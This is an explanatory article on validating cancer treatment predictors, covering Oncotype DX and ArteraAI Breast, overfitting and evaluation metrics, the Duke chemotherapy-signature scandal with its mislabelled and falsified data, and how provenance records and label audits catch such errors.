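# Validating computational predictors that guide cancer treatment: independent testing, data provenance and labelling audits

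## What a treatment-guiding predictor is and what must be shown about it

In cancer medicine, a computational predictor combines a laboratory assay or a medical image with a fixed series of computing steps that turn one patient's data into a score or a recommendation. The data can come from gene activity in the tumour, a microscope slide, a scan or the health record. Doctors use the result to decide whether a patient needs chemotherapy after surgery, or which drug to give.

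Early breast cancer shows why doctors want these predictors. After surgery, many patients whose tumours grow in response to oestrogen stay well on hormone-blocking drugs alone, known as endocrine therapy. Others relapse unless they also have chemotherapy, and doctors often cannot tell from the usual examinations which patients need it. A wrong choice means either months of needless side effects or a recurrence that chemotherapy might have prevented.

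### From tumour sample to score

The Oncotype DX test uses a piece of the tumour preserved in formalin and paraffin wax. A laboratory extracts RNA, the working copy that a cell makes of a gene when the gene is active, and measures how much the sample contains for each of 21 genes. Sixteen are cancer-related and five are reference genes. Badly preserved tissue yields less RNA for every gene, so the laboratory reports the RNA level of each cancer gene relative to the reference genes. Each cancer gene's result runs from 0 to 15, and each additional unit means roughly twice as much RNA.

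The developers chose the genes long before any patient's sample arrived, a step that statisticians call feature selection. They began with about 250 candidates from the literature, gene databases and earlier experiments. Three studies with 447 patients in all gave them the final list and the weights, as *A population-based study of tumor gene expression* recounts. Related genes first go into groups; the proliferation group, for instance, is the average of five genes linked to cell division. The unscaled score is then:

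0.47 × HER2 group − 0.34 × oestrogen group + 1.04 × proliferation group + 0.10 × invasion group + 0.05 × CD68 − 0.08 × GSTM1 − 0.07 × BAG1

Genes whose activity is associated with fewer recurrences have a minus sign. To get the reported score, the laboratory subtracts 6.7 from the unscaled score, multiplies by 20 and limits the result to between 0 and 100. For example, an invented tumour has group values of 8 for HER2, 10 for oestrogen, 7 for proliferation and 8 for invasion, and values of 8, 7 and 8 for the three single genes. Its unscaled score is 7.72 and its reported score is 20. If all five proliferation genes were twice as active, the reported score would be 41.

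The formula for the 21-gene recurrence score does not determine the cutoffs or the treatment advice attached to them. The original cutoffs, 18 and 31, divided patients into low, intermediate and high groups. TAILORx, a later trial with 9,719 women, led to different cutoffs. According to Bernhardt, Dasari and colleagues (2020), in *Discordance in 21-gene recurrence scores between paired breast cancer samples*, women over 50 with scores below 26 did no worse on endocrine therapy alone, while women under 50 with scores from 16 to 25 still gained some benefit from chemotherapy. A score of 20 therefore leads to different advice at age 65 than at 45.

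ArteraAI Breast is software that uses an image of a patient's tumour to classify the risk of distant metastasis, meaning spread to other organs, as high or low. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it for sale on 4 May 2026 through the 510(k) route, which is for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how the software is used. The laboratory stains a thin slice of the removed tumour with the ordinary pink and purple dyes, scans it at 40-fold magnification and checks that the image is sharp and shows all the tissue. It then uploads the scan with the patient's age, the tumour's size and the state of the lymph nodes. A neural network reduces the image to numerical features, which it learned from thousands of earlier slides, and combines them with the clinical facts into a raw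 score. The report reads "high" if the score is above a cutoff and "low" otherwise. The developers chose the cutoff so that both groups would make sense to clinicians and hold enough patients for later validation, not because chemotherapy begins to help at that score.

Unlike the 21-gene score, the network's score cannot be recomputed by hand, and nobody can say in biological terms why a given slide scores high. The Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, made a similar point in *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012) about tests that combine many molecules. When a score has no clear biological explanation, its validation has to rely more on statistical checks.

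### Training, testing and overfitting

Developers build a predictor on a training set of patients whose outcomes they know, then judge it on a test set of patients whose data they did not use to build it. They keep the sets separate because a predictor can overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in the training set that other patients will not share.

The danger of overfitting is greatest when features outnumber patients. Suppose a laboratory measures 10,000 genes in 20 patients, ten of whom relapsed, and no gene has anything to do with relapse. If each gene reads high or low at random in each patient, the probability that a given gene matches the outcome in at least 16 of the 20 patients is about 0.6%, so we would expect about 59 genes to do so. A signature built from those genes will fit the 20 patients well but predict relapse in the next 20 no better than chance. Adding weights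 makes the problem worse, because 20 patients give only 20 equations, and 20 or more adjustable weights can almost always reproduce every outcome exactly. The Institute of Medicine warned that a perfect fit is nearly always available, whether or not the measurements have any true association with the outcome.

More patients help, but for rare outcomes the number of events matters more than the number of patients. Artera's developers had data on 11,935 patients, with 997 distant metastases. A test set can still mislead if it comes from the same hospital and machine as the training set, because the two share quirks that data from future patients will lack.

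### Three kinds of evidence

Analytical validation is evidence that a test measures what it should and gives repeatable results across laboratories and instruments. For ArteraAI Breast, three laboratories each scanned the same 50 specimens on five days. On one of the two scanner models, 47 of the 50 fell in the same risk group on all 15 scans. The other three lay near the cutoff, where a small change in score can change the risk group. One of them was classed as low risk on every scan at one laboratory and high risk on every scan at another, although the scores varied by only about 4%.

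The tissue also adds variation. Bernhardt and colleagues took two samples of the same tumour from each of 25 women, on average 18 days apart and with no treatment in between, and calculated a 21-gene score for both. The scores differed by more than four points in seven of the 16 women under 50 and in one of the nine older women. They used their own version of the assay, with one proliferation gene fewer, so the commercial test may vary less. A predictor is the assay and the formula together, because the same formula may not give the same score with another assay. *Oncotype DX Breast Cancer recurrence score resists inter-assay reproducibility* reports that the published formula did not reproduce the score when used with a different manufacturer's kit.

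Clinical validation is evidence that the score is associated with the outcome it is meant to predict, in the patients for whom doctors will use it. The National Academy of Medicine's *Breast Cancer Management in the TAILORx Era* describes the first such trial of the 21-gene test, which used stored tumours from 668 women who had taken the hormone-blocking drug tamoxifen in an earlier study. Within ten years the cancer had come back elsewhere in the body in 6.8% of women with low scores, 14.3% of those with intermediate scores and 30.5% of those with high scores.

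Papers report such an association in several ways, which an invented example helps to distinguish. In it, 10 of 100 patients with low scores relapse within five years, compared with 30 of 100 with high scores.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who relapsed had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1. Here the AUC is 0.66.

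A predictor is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the rates observed in patients. If the predictor had given risks of 20% and 60%, its ranking of patients, and so its AUC, would be unchanged, but it would have predicted 80 relapses where 40 occurred. A patient deciding whether to have chemotherapy needs to know the risk itself, so Aldea, Salto-Tellez and colleagues ask developers to report calibration as well as ranking in *ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in oncology (EBAI)*.

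The hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in two groups, among the people still free of the event at each moment. A ratio of 1 means no difference. In the example it is about 3.4 for high against low scores, if the ratio stays constant over the five years. Hazard ratios can also compare treated with untreated patients, so a reader has to check which groups a given ratio compares.

In ArteraAI Breast's validation study of 1,271 patients, 2.8% of the low-risk group and 16.6% of the high-risk group had distant metastases within ten years. The score separates the groups clearly, but its calibration is less certain. The software's report gives patients the rates seen in this cohort, and 81% of the cohort came from a single site. Among the 63 African American patients in the high-risk group, the ten-year rate was 6.4%, compared with 20.1% among white patients. The 6.4% is based on four events,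 too few to show whether the score overstates risk for African American patients or the difference is due to chance.

A predictor can pass the analytical stage and still fail the clinical one. At MD Anderson Cancer Center, Francisco Esteva and colleagues ran the 21-gene test on tumours from 149 patients without cancer in the lymph nodes. CancerNetwork's *Multigene assay predicts breast ca recurrence* reported that the assay measured known markers reliably, but the score was not significantly associated with recurrence over ten years (P = 0.16). Esteva's explanation was that the developers had built the score on women taking tamoxifen, and it did not predict recurrence in women who had not taken the drug. The study was also small enough to miss a modest association.

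A clinically valid score can be useless if doctors can already judge the same risk from the tumour's size and the lymph nodes, or if there is no better treatment to switch to. Showing clinical utility requires evidence that patients do better when doctors use the test than when they do not. The Institute of Medicine wanted the comparison made against current care without the test.

The OPTIMA trial, which reported in June 2026, offers such evidence for Prosigna, a 50-gene test. The trial included more than 4,400 patients with high-risk disease. *Genomic test co-invented by UBC researchers* (UBC News, 2026), published by the university where one of the test's inventors works, reports that patients aged 40 and over with low scores had nearly identical outcomes with chemotherapy and with hormone therapy alone. This finding applies to the patients and treatments in the trial. *The Use of Genomic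 Assays to Guide Chemotherapy in Breast Cancer* (Kalinsky, 2026) notes that OPTIMA included patients with four to nine affected lymph nodes, whom the earlier large trials had excluded, and required premenopausal women to have at least three years of treatment to suppress the ovaries.

### Prognostic and treatment-predictive scores

A prognostic predictor estimates how a patient will fare whatever the treatment. A treatment-predictive one identifies which patients gain more, or less, from a given treatment. Extend the invented example by giving a drug to half of a larger group of patients, chosen at random:

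| Score | Relapse without the drug | Relapse with the drug | Relapses prevented per 100 treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| High | 30% | 30% | 0 |

The score forecasts relapse equally well in both columns, with an AUC of 0.66 and a hazard ratio of 3.4 in each. It cannot show who should get the drug, because the drug does nothing for anyone. Yet a researcher who had only the "with the drug" column would see 90% of low scorers and 70% of high scorers stay well, and could easily call the first group "sensitive" and the second "resistant". The researcher would need the untreated column to see that the same percentages stay well without the drug.

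If relapse among treated high scorers fell to 15% and the other figures stayed the same, the drug would prevent 15 relapses per 100 high scorers and none among low scorers. Statisticians call this difference in effect a treatment interaction, and a treatment-predictive claim requires one.

A common case falls in between. If the drug halves everyone's risk, relapse drops from 10% to 5% in low scorers and from 30% to 15% in high scorers. The hazard ratio for the drug is about the same in both groups, but treating 100 people prevents 5 relapses among low scorers and 15 among high scorers. With these numbers, a prognostic score can reasonably help a low-risk patient to decline a toxic drug. This reasoning depends on trials having shown that the drug reduces risk by about the same proportion across the range of scores.

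ArteraAI Breast's figures show that, without randomisation, comparing outcomes between treatment groups reveals little about a treatment's effect. Among patients with high scores, the ten-year metastasis rate was 17.0% in those who had received chemotherapy and 12.4% in those who had received endocrine therapy only. The difference is more likely to have arisen because doctors gave chemotherapy to the patients they were most worried about than because chemotherapy was harmful, and the margins of error overlap. The FDA cleared the software for prognostic use only.

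FDA (2025) set the same limit on Artera's prostate test, authorising it to provide "prognostic risk estimates". Artera's announcement used "prognosticate" for the authorised function but described the company as a developer of "prognostic and predictive cancer tests". Both statements can be true, but a hurried reader could take the authorisation to cover prediction.

The first validation of the 21-gene test did not establish whether the score was linked to the benefit of chemotherapy. *Gene expression and benefit of chemotherapy* (2006) describes a separate test for interaction between score and treatment, in a trial that had given some women tamoxifen and others tamoxifen plus chemotherapy. That trial, NSABP B-20, had also supplied one of the three training studies, so the interaction test was not fully independent of the score's development. Aldea and colleagues put prognostic and treatment-predictive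 tools in separate classes, with an interaction test as the main measure for treatment-predictive tools.

Several decisions determine whether a new score guides patients' treatment: a journal accepts the paper, a hospital lets a trial assign drugs by the score, and a regulator or laboratory director allows routine use. The Institute of Medicine drew a "bright line" before the trial stage. By then, the test should be fully defined, validated and locked, meaning that it no longer changes. In October 2007, when Duke University began the first of three trials that chose patients' chemotherapy by gene signature, it was far from settled what had to be checked, by whom, and before which of these decisions.

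## How mislabelled data reached patients: the Duke chemotherapy signatures

In October 2006 the oncologist Anil Potti, his mentor Joseph Nevins and other colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* the method behind the signatures used in Duke's trials. They had derived gene signatures for seven common chemotherapy drugs from cancer cells grown in the laboratory rather than from treated patients. The signatures for docetaxel and doxorubicin later guided treatment in a breast cancer trial at Duke. The university's two lung cancer trials used signatures for cisplatin and pemetrexed, which the group published in October 2007, and one for vinorelbine, which it appears never to have published. By August 2009 more than 200 other papers had cited the 2006 paper. Doctors at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston wanted to use the approach and asked two of the centre's biostatisticians, Keith Baggerly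 and Kevin Coombes, to help. The two could not reproduce the results, and this led to the discovery of most of the errors.

### How the 2006 method worked

The Duke group started from the NCI-60, a panel of 60 human tumour cell lines on which the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) tests drugs. A laboratory puts cells from one line into six wells, treats five with successive tenfold dilutions of the drug and leaves the sixth untreated. The dose that halves growth, called the GI50, shows how sensitive the line is. *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) points out that these results are public for every chemotherapy drug in use, so a method that worked on them could have been used very widely.

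For each drug, the group picked the most sensitive and the most resistant cell lines, 22 in all for doxorubicin. They then compared the lines' microarray profiles, which record the activity of thousands of genes at once, and kept the genes that differed most between the sensitive and resistant lines. The published lists had 50 entries for docetaxel, 85 for pemetrexed and 45 for cisplatin, for which the group used a different panel of 30 lines.

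The software, binreg, next condensed the selected genes into a few "metagenes", which statisticians call principal components. Each metagene is a weighted sum of the genes. A standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, sets the weights so that the first metagene captures as much of the variation between samples as possible. The genes were chosen because they differed between sensitive and resistant lines, so the first metagene tends to separate those lines almost automatically.

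The last step was a probit regression, which turns the metagenes into a probability:

probability of sensitivity = Φ(a + b₁m₁ + b₂m₂ + …)

Here m₁ and m₂ are a tumour's metagene values, and the software fits a, b₁ and b₂ on the cell lines. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which converts a sum of 0 into 50%, a sum of 1 into 84% and a sum of −1 into 16%. To predict for a patient, the researchers ran the tumour on a microarray, calculated its metagene values and read off the probability.

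Binreg took the two groups of cell lines only as 0s and 1s. If someone swaps the codes, every probability p becomes 1 − p, so a patient with an 84% chance of responding appears to have a 16% chance, and the output looks just as orderly.

### The errors in the published data

The simplest error was that gene labels were shifted by one row. Each row of a microarray table holds the readings of one probe set, the group of probes that measures one gene, under a label such as 1881_at. *Microarrays*, a letter to *Nature Medicine* by Coombes, Wang and Baggerly (2007), showed that the published gene lists gave the label of the row next to the correct one, for example 1881_at where the software had selected 1882_at. Potti and Nevins acknowledged the mistake in a reply printed with the letter, but argued that it did not affect their results because the cell lines, not the printed list, define the model.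 That is correct for the calculation, but a biologist would use the list to judge whether the signature made sense, and it named the wrong genes. The same shift appeared in the October 2007 *Journal of Clinical Oncology* paper that introduced the cisplatin and pemetrexed signatures, about nine months after Duke had first acknowledged it.

With the rows moved back, Baggerly and Coombes could match all 85 pemetrexed entries but only 41 of the 45 for cisplatin. The other four were probe sets for the DNA repair genes ERCC1 (two probe sets), ERCC4 and FANCM. Cells that repair DNA well can resist cisplatin, and the Duke paper had cited these genes as a sign that the signature was biologically plausible. Two of the four probe sets were on a companion chip, not the one that had produced the data, so the software could not have selected them.

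The docetaxel list had a similar problem with more serious consequences. Binreg produced only 31 of the list's 50 genes. Fourteen of the other 19 appear in the study that supplied the test patients, where they distinguished responders from non-responders. If those genes entered the model, information about the test patients' outcomes had leaked into the predictor, and a good test result would prove little. Potti and Nevins denied this. According to Baggerly's chronology in *Forensic Bioinformatics* (2011), in May 2007 they had attributed the unexplained genes to random variation, and in June Nevins accepted that the lists were not random but maintained that the results held.

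Reversed labels were the fault most dangerous to patients. The 2006 paper tested the doxorubicin signature on leukaemia samples from 122 patients and counted 23 as sensitive and 99 as resistant. The study that had collected the samples counted 94 as sensitive and 28 as resistant to daunorubicin, a close relative of doxorubicin. The training data were also reversed. The sensitive group included a cell line called NCI/ADR-RES, short for "adriamycin resistant" after doxorubicin's brand name. According to the NCI's GI50 values, the lines labelled sensitive to pemetrexed were the resistant ones. Baggerly and Coombes compared 12 sources, including figures, posted files and lists of cell lines, for information on ten drugs. They found at least one reversal for every drug they could check more than once.

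A signature that works should fail when its labels are reversed. Yet a 2008 paper from the Duke group reported better-than-chance predictions for four drugs, although its figures showed correct labels for two of them and reversed labels for the other two. Either the mistake was confined to the figures, or the reported success did not come from the signatures.

Baggerly and Coombes also compared every pair of columns in the posted file and found that only 84 of the 122 leukaemia test samples were distinct. Fourteen appeared twice, six appeared three times and four appeared four times. One sample was labelled sensitive in one column and resistant in three others. Duke explained that the same samples had been in several public data files, and in August 2008 it replaced the file with a list of 95 samples. That list had 15 repeats, six of them with contradictory labels. Of the 48 distinct samples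 that the original study had classed as sensitive, the corrected list labelled 29 resistant and six both sensitive and resistant.

The critics also objected that binreg calculated the metagene weights from the training and test samples together. Potti and Nevins replied that this was appropriate because the calculation used no patient outcomes and helped to adjust for differences between cell lines and tumours. They were right about outcomes, but if the weights depend on the patients being tested, the same tumour can score differently in a different batch, which a locked predictor must not allow. When Coombes and colleagues kept the training and test samples apart, the first metagene completely separated the sensitive and resistant cell lines, but the breast tumours fell between them, with responders and non-responders mixed together. Predictions from randomly chosen cell lines were just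 as good.

Potti and Nevins had a further defence, which was that the method had worked again elsewhere. A 2007 paper in *Lancet Oncology* applied the signatures to women in a European breast cancer trial and suggested that choosing drugs this way could raise the response rate from 44% to 70%. Baggerly and Coombes found several problems with it:

- The laboratory had run all the samples from one treatment arm on different dates, and on a different scanner, from those of the other arm. Any difference between the arms could therefore have come from the machine.
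- Across this paper and the 2006 one, the group had used three different rules to combine single-drug probabilities into one for a drug combination, without stating any of them. One rule added four probabilities and subtracted their product. Four drugs at 50% each would give 1.94, although no probability can exceed 1, and the group rescaled the results to fit.
- The best single-drug result was for cyclophosphamide, with an AUC of 0.943. Baggerly and Coombes obtained 0.348 from their own reconstruction, which is worse than chance. Cyclophosphamide has no direct effect on cells in a dish, because the body must first convert it into its active form, so the cell lines could not have shown who was sensitive to it.

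Nevins said in October 2009 that his team had made these predictions blind, with only the gene data. Baggerly (2012), in *The Importance of Reproducibility in High-Throughput Biology*, showed part of the sample information supplied to Duke, which listed each patient's treatment arm and whether the tumour had responded.

Baggerly and Coombes also tried the method with the errors removed, and its predictions were no better than chance, so correcting the labels would not have made the signatures work.

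### The 59 ovarian tumours

The only reported test of the cisplatin signature on patients' tumours was in the 2007 paper, which stated that the signature had predicted response in 59 ovarian cancers from GSE3149, a public data set with 153 samples, but did not say which 59. Duke posted the data for the 59 in early November 2009. Within days Baggerly (2009), in *Exploring Data Posted for Cisplatin and Pemetrexed*, had compared the posted data with 146 original array files from the earlier Duke study of these tumours. Two different arrays almost never match across thousands of gene readings, so a near-perfect correlation between two columns shows that they came from the same array.

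Forty-three of the 59 columns in the validation set matched an original array, and all 43 had the wrong sample name. For 12 of them, the patient named in the file had the opposite response to the true patient. The other 16 columns matched no original array. In these columns, probe sets that normally read high read low, and vice versa, which indicated that the gene labels were attached to the wrong rows. Six of these 16 also had names that belonged to tumours among the 43.

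The outcome counts also differed. For the posted names, the original clinical records listed 40 responders, 15 non-responders and four patients without a recorded response, whereas the published figure showed 36 responders and 23 non-responders. Baggerly concluded that nobody should use results from these data to guide therapy until the problems were fixed, and sent his report to Duke on 9 November 2009.

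### The trials, the outside review and the closure

By then the signatures had been choosing drugs for patients for more than two years. The Institute of Medicine gives the following details of the three trials, with enrolment as Duke reported it in July 2010:

| Trial | Patients | Choice that the signatures guided | Planned | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOP0602 | Advanced lung cancer | Cisplatin or pemetrexed, each with gemcitabine | 80 | 47 |
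| TOP0703 | Early lung cancer, after surgery | Vinorelbine or pemetrexed, each with cisplatin | 117 | 24 |
| BOP0801 | Early breast cancer, before surgery | Doxorubicin or docetaxel | 270 | 56 |

In its introduction, the Institute of Medicine gives the usual account that the trials opened between October 2007 and April 2008, but in its more detailed appendix on the case, it reports that TOP0602 began enrolling patients in June 2007. Baggerly and Coombes had already told the Duke group in April 2007 that they did not think the method worked.

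Duke's own researchers also had doubts. In a grant application of March 2008, Potti wrote that his group had not validated the pemetrexed signature on patient samples and that it was probably premature to use it to sort patients. The TOP0703 trial was already using it, and the trial's protocol of the following month cited accuracy above 85%, a figure that came from cell lines. In May Holly Dressman, a co-author of the key papers, wrote to Nevins that the topotecan signature was "a big mess" and that she was beginning to wonder whether it was real. In July the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida opened a trial whose protocol cited the Duke paper for its topotecan and doxorubicin signatures. The trial enrolled four patients before it closed in October 2009.

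Bradford Perez, a medical student in Potti's laboratory, had put his concerns in writing by then. According to The Cancer Letter's *ORI's Deal with Potti Doesn't Address The Role Duke Deans Played* (2015), they reached Duke's deans in March 2008, and Perez was assured that Nevins and Potti would check their own data sets. Dyer's *University silenced student's concerns about research, memo suggests* (2015) reported claims that senior staff had urged Perez not to blow the whistle. Duke officials later told the Institute of Medicine that nobody had come forward until the university began its own investigation.

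Baggerly and Coombes learned of the trials in June 2009, and their paper appeared online in September. That month NCI reviewers found discrepancies in a proposal for another lung cancer trial using the Duke signatures, rejected it and contacted the university. Duke suspended enrolment in October. Its institutional review board, which protects research participants, then asked two outside statisticians whether the Duke group had adequately answered the criticisms and whether the methods remained valid.

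In December the reviewers called the predictors "scientifically valid", but wrote that they could not find the methods described in enough detail to repeat the findings. They saw no danger to patients from the pemetrexed signature because they believed no trial was using it, but TOP0703 had used it since opening. At Nevins's request, the university's leaders withheld Baggerly's report on the 59 ovarian tumours from the reviewers, later explaining that it might have biased the review. Duke announced in January 2010 that it would restart the trials, and the trial registry shows them open again in February.

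The review had examined whether the approach could work on the data that Duke supplied, but nobody had traced those data to their source. In April 2010 the NCI discovered that one of its grants was helping to pay for TOP0602. It asked for the data and code behind the cisplatin signature and could not reproduce the results. In June it told the Duke group to produce the original raw data. On 16 July The Cancer Letter reported that Potti had falsely claimed to have been a Rhodes Scholar. Three days later 31 biostatisticians and bioinformatics experts wrote to the NCI's director about the trials, and on 23 July Duke suspended the trials again.

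William Barry, a Duke statistician, then found the original laboratory measurements for the ovarian cell lines on which the group had also tested the cisplatin signature. They differed from the values Duke had given the NCI. The signature predicted sensitivity with the altered values, but the association disappeared with the true ones. Duke reported the corrupted data to the NCI on 22 October and ended the trials in November, although the Institute of Medicine's table dates the end of TOP0703 to February 2011. Potti resigned on 19 November. Between that month and January 2012, journals retracted the main papers. Some of these journals had earlier rejected Baggerly's letters.

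### How many patients, and what harm

The Cancer Letter and *The Importance of Reproducibility in High-Throughput Biology* (Baggerly, 2025) both report the usual figure of 117 patients for the three trials. The enrolment figures that Duke gave the Institute of Medicine add up to 127. Neither publication explains the difference, so it is safest to say that about 120 people took part, not counting the Moffitt patients.

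Duke argued that the trials harmed nobody, because most of the patients had late-stage disease and the signatures only chose between existing treatments. But 80 of the 127 patients were in the two trials for early cancer, where treatment aims at a cure. The point about existing treatments is stronger, because signatures that were no better than chance would have assigned patients more or less at random between drugs that doctors already used. The danger would have been greater if the method had worked, because the reversed pemetrexed labels would then have steered patients towards the wrong drug, as Baggerly and Coombes warned.

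Outside specialists disagreed about the case of Joyce Shoffner, who was treated in the breast cancer trial. In The Cancer Letter's *The Price of Deception*, Matthew Goetz, an oncologist at the Mayo Clinic, accepted that the predictor was bad and thought her distress understandable, but did not see that the trial itself had physically hurt her. Another reviewer, Griggs of the University of Michigan, emphasised the damage to patients' trust in research. Trial patients had also consented on false grounds, because their consent forms stated that the predictor had seemed in early studies to identify an effective drug with about 80% accuracy. One lawsuit alleged that a patient had undergone an unnecessary second biopsy.

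No court decided whether the trials had harmed patients. Dyer (2015), in *Duke University settles lawsuits alleging that patients were harmed in chemotherapy trials*, counted eight lawsuits by patients or their estates, while Baggerly counts at least 11 settlements. According to Coombes, nobody involved admitted guilt. The evidence supports the conclusion that the trials exposed patients to risk on the basis of false claims, but it does not show how many fared worse because of the drug they received.

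### What was error and what was falsified

In 2007 Coombes and colleagues wrote that they did not believe any of the errors were intentional. Most of the errors they found could have happened by accident. Sorting one column of a spreadsheet without the others can produce a shifted list, and forgetting which group is coded as 0 can reverse the labels.

The federal finding eight years later concerned different acts. The Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in research funded by the US health department, relied on Duke's own investigation and further analysis. HHS's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) announced its conclusion that Potti had engaged in research misconduct, and The Cancer Letter printed the full text. The office found that he had:

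- reversed the recorded response of 24 of 133 patients in a manuscript on the doxorubicin predictor;
- switched the recurrence outcome for 46 of 89 samples in a file meant to validate a lung cancer predictor;
- changed drug-sensitivity values in the cisplatin data sent to the NCI in 2010;
- stated in a grant application that six of 33 patients had responded to the drug dasatinib, when only four had enrolled and none had responded.

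The office also found that nine published papers reported false data because Potti had disregarded "accepted scientific methodology". Potti neither admitted nor denied the findings. The settlement required supervision of any federally funded health research he took up within five years, which some accounts wrongly described as an outright ban.

The notice does not mention the shifted rows, the duplicated leukaemia samples or the scrambled names of the ovarian tumours, and it does not establish who caused them. Coombes saw a sign of manipulation in the changes to the record of which patients had responded, because they always made the predictions look better. Accidental mistakes would be expected to hurt a predictor at least as often as they help it. Such changes can be hard to see. Among the 133 patients in the doxorubicin manuscript, 12 responders were listed as non-responders and 12 non-responders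 as responders, so the totals of 34 responders and 99 non-responders still matched the original trial. The signature passed its test with the altered records and failed with the correct ones.

Different checks would have caught the different faults:

| Fault | Can honest error explain it? | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Gene lists shifted by one row | Yes; Duke blamed a software problem | Run the software again and compare its list with the printed one |
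| Genes that the software could not have selected | Possibly, through editing by hand | Look up every listed probe set on the chip that was used |
| Sensitive and resistant labels reversed | Yes, especially with 0/1 codes | Compare labels and totals with the source study and the GI50 data |
| Duplicated leukaemia samples | Yes; public files overlapped | Correlate every pair of samples |
| Ovarian sample and gene labels wrong | Possibly; the cause is unknown | Match each column to its original array file |
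| Patient responses and recurrences switched | No; found to be falsified | Compare each patient with the original clinical record |
| Cisplatin sensitivity values changed | No; found to be falsified | Compare each value with the laboratory's first measurements |

Outsiders could run the first five checks once Duke had posted its files, and Baggerly and Coombes did. The last two required records from the clinic or laboratory where the data originated. Duke had those records for the cisplatin measurements throughout, but Barry compared them with the analysis file only in 2010, after the trials had enrolled their last patients.

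## Recording where the data came from and auditing the labels

A check like Barry's is often impossible because the analysis file is a spreadsheet that several people have edited, and nothing in it links the data to the machine or clinic they came from. A provenance record preserves those links. In a labelling audit, someone uses them to check that every sample, feature, treatment and outcome is labelled correctly.

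### What a provenance record holds

In a 2025 talk, Baggerly listed the commonest mistakes in large laboratory datasets. Researchers mix up the labels of samples, genes or patient groups, or they compare groups that differ in something other than the disease. Most mix-ups are simple switches or offsets, and incomplete documentation hides them. A good record has enough detail to expose each kind. An invented entry for one patient in a breast cancer study might look like this:

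| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Patient and consent | Study number BR-0417; consent form version 3, signed 12 March 2024, covers genetic tests and reuse of data |
| Collection | Surgical specimen, left breast, Hospital B, 2 April 2024; in formalin after 40 minutes, for 22 hours |
| Handling | Block 0417-2; technician 06 extracted RNA on 15 April with reagent lot 7731 |
| Measurement | Plate 12, well C07, 18 April; scanner 2, software version 4.1 |
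| Raw file | BR0417_P12_C07; SHA-256 checksum beginning 9f2c71 |
| Identity checks | 48 of 48 DNA variants match the patient's blood; recorded sex female, gene activity female |
| Treatment | Endocrine therapy from 20 May 2024; source: pharmacy record |
| Outcome | Distant relapse, 9 November 2025; source: scan and biopsy reports; two readers agreed without seeing the score |
| Exclusions | First array from this block removed on 17 April 2024 for low RNA quality, before any outcome was known |
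| Analysis | Row 212 of cohort file 5; script build_cohort, version a41e7d, produced the file and the study's main results table |

A checksum is a short string that a program computes from the entire content of a file. If someone changes one digit, the program gives a different string, so anyone can confirm years later that a file is the one the scanner produced. A matching checksum does not show that the original file was correct.

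The record should list every exclusion with its date and reason, because dropping a few patients after seeing their outcomes can make almost any result look better. The last line lets an outsider run the script on the raw files and compare the new table with the published one. Anyone who finds a mistake should add a dated correction and leave the old entry readable.

A predictor's apparent accuracy can depend as much on where samples were collected as on what was measured. One study of early ovarian cancer reported that 16 small molecules in blood serum separated patients from women without cancer with 100% accuracy. McShane (2018) showed that one collection site had supplied 11 cancer samples and 27 normal ones, while the other two had supplied 35 cancer samples and no normal ones. Classifying every sample from those two sites as cancer and the rest as normal, without using the blood measurements,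 would give an AUC of 0.88. The molecules may still detect cancer, but nobody can tell how much of the accuracy came from differences in how the sites handled their samples.

### The audit

The audit should begin by checking that each sample came from the named patient, because every later check assumes it. People differ at millions of single letters of DNA (single nucleotide polymorphisms, or SNPs), but one person's blood and tumour match at nearly all of them. At a SNP with two equally common versions, two unrelated people have the same pair of versions 37.5% of the time. They match at 20 such SNPs about once in 330 million pairs. A cohort of 1,000 patients contains 499,500 pairs, so comparing ten SNPs would give about 27 false matches, and comparing 20 would give almost none.

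In *Genetic sex validation for sample tracking in next-generation sequencing clinical testing*, Hu, Korchina and colleagues (2024) used 96 SNPs to track 25,015 clinical samples through two groups of American sequencing laboratories. The laboratories tested each sample separately from the main sequencing and compared the two results. They found no sample swaps inside the laboratories.

Tumours complicate the comparison because they often lose one copy of a stretch of chromosome, so a patient who inherited two different versions of a SNP there appears to have only one. *HYSYS* (Schröder, Corbin and Papenfuss, 2016) avoids the problem by comparing only SNPs where the two inherited versions are identical, which cancer rarely changes. Cancer clinics also tend to sequence a small panel of genes, but most matching software had been written for whole genomes or all protein-coding genes. *Genotyping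 from targeted NGS data based on a small set of SNPs* (Yosifov, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) adapts an existing tool to such panels.

An auditor without separate DNA data can compare the SNPs in RNA sequences instead. The auditor can also check whether a tumour's gene-copy profile fits its gene-activity profile, because extra copies of a gene usually make it more active. *A Network Analysis of Multiple Myeloma Related Gene Signatures* reports that 10 of 246 such pairs of profiles in a public myeloma dataset did not fit.

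Repeated samples from one person can show which sample was mixed up. *Large scale proteomic studies create novel privacy considerations* describes 18 mismatches between protein and DNA profiles among 5,132 in a study of lung disease. In eight, protein profiles from several visits all matched another person's DNA, so the DNA sample was probably the wrong one. In four, the protein profile from only one visit disagreed with the DNA, which suggests that two people's blood plasma samples were swapped that day. The other six people had given only one sample of each kind, so the researchers could not tell which was wrong.

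The second check compares recorded sex with the activity of sex-linked genes, and it needs no new laboratory work if gene activity has already been measured. XIST, which silences one of the two X chromosomes, is active in women's cells, while Y-chromosome genes such as RPS4Y1 and KDM5D are active in men's. In *Whose sample is it anyway?*, Toker, Feng and Pavlidis (2016) used these three genes to sort the samples in each dataset into two clusters, then compared the clusters with the recorded sex.

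A mismatch between a sample's DNA and the recorded sex can have causes other than a swap, so it needs investigation. Hu and colleagues found 110 samples whose DNA contradicted the sex on the request form or for which the form gave none. In 46 cases the form was wrong or incomplete, in six a clinic had sent the wrong sample, and in two the error occurred during DNA extraction. Eight patients had received bone marrow or stem cell transplants, so their blood carried a donor's DNA, and four participants were transgender. The other 44 cases remained unexplained.

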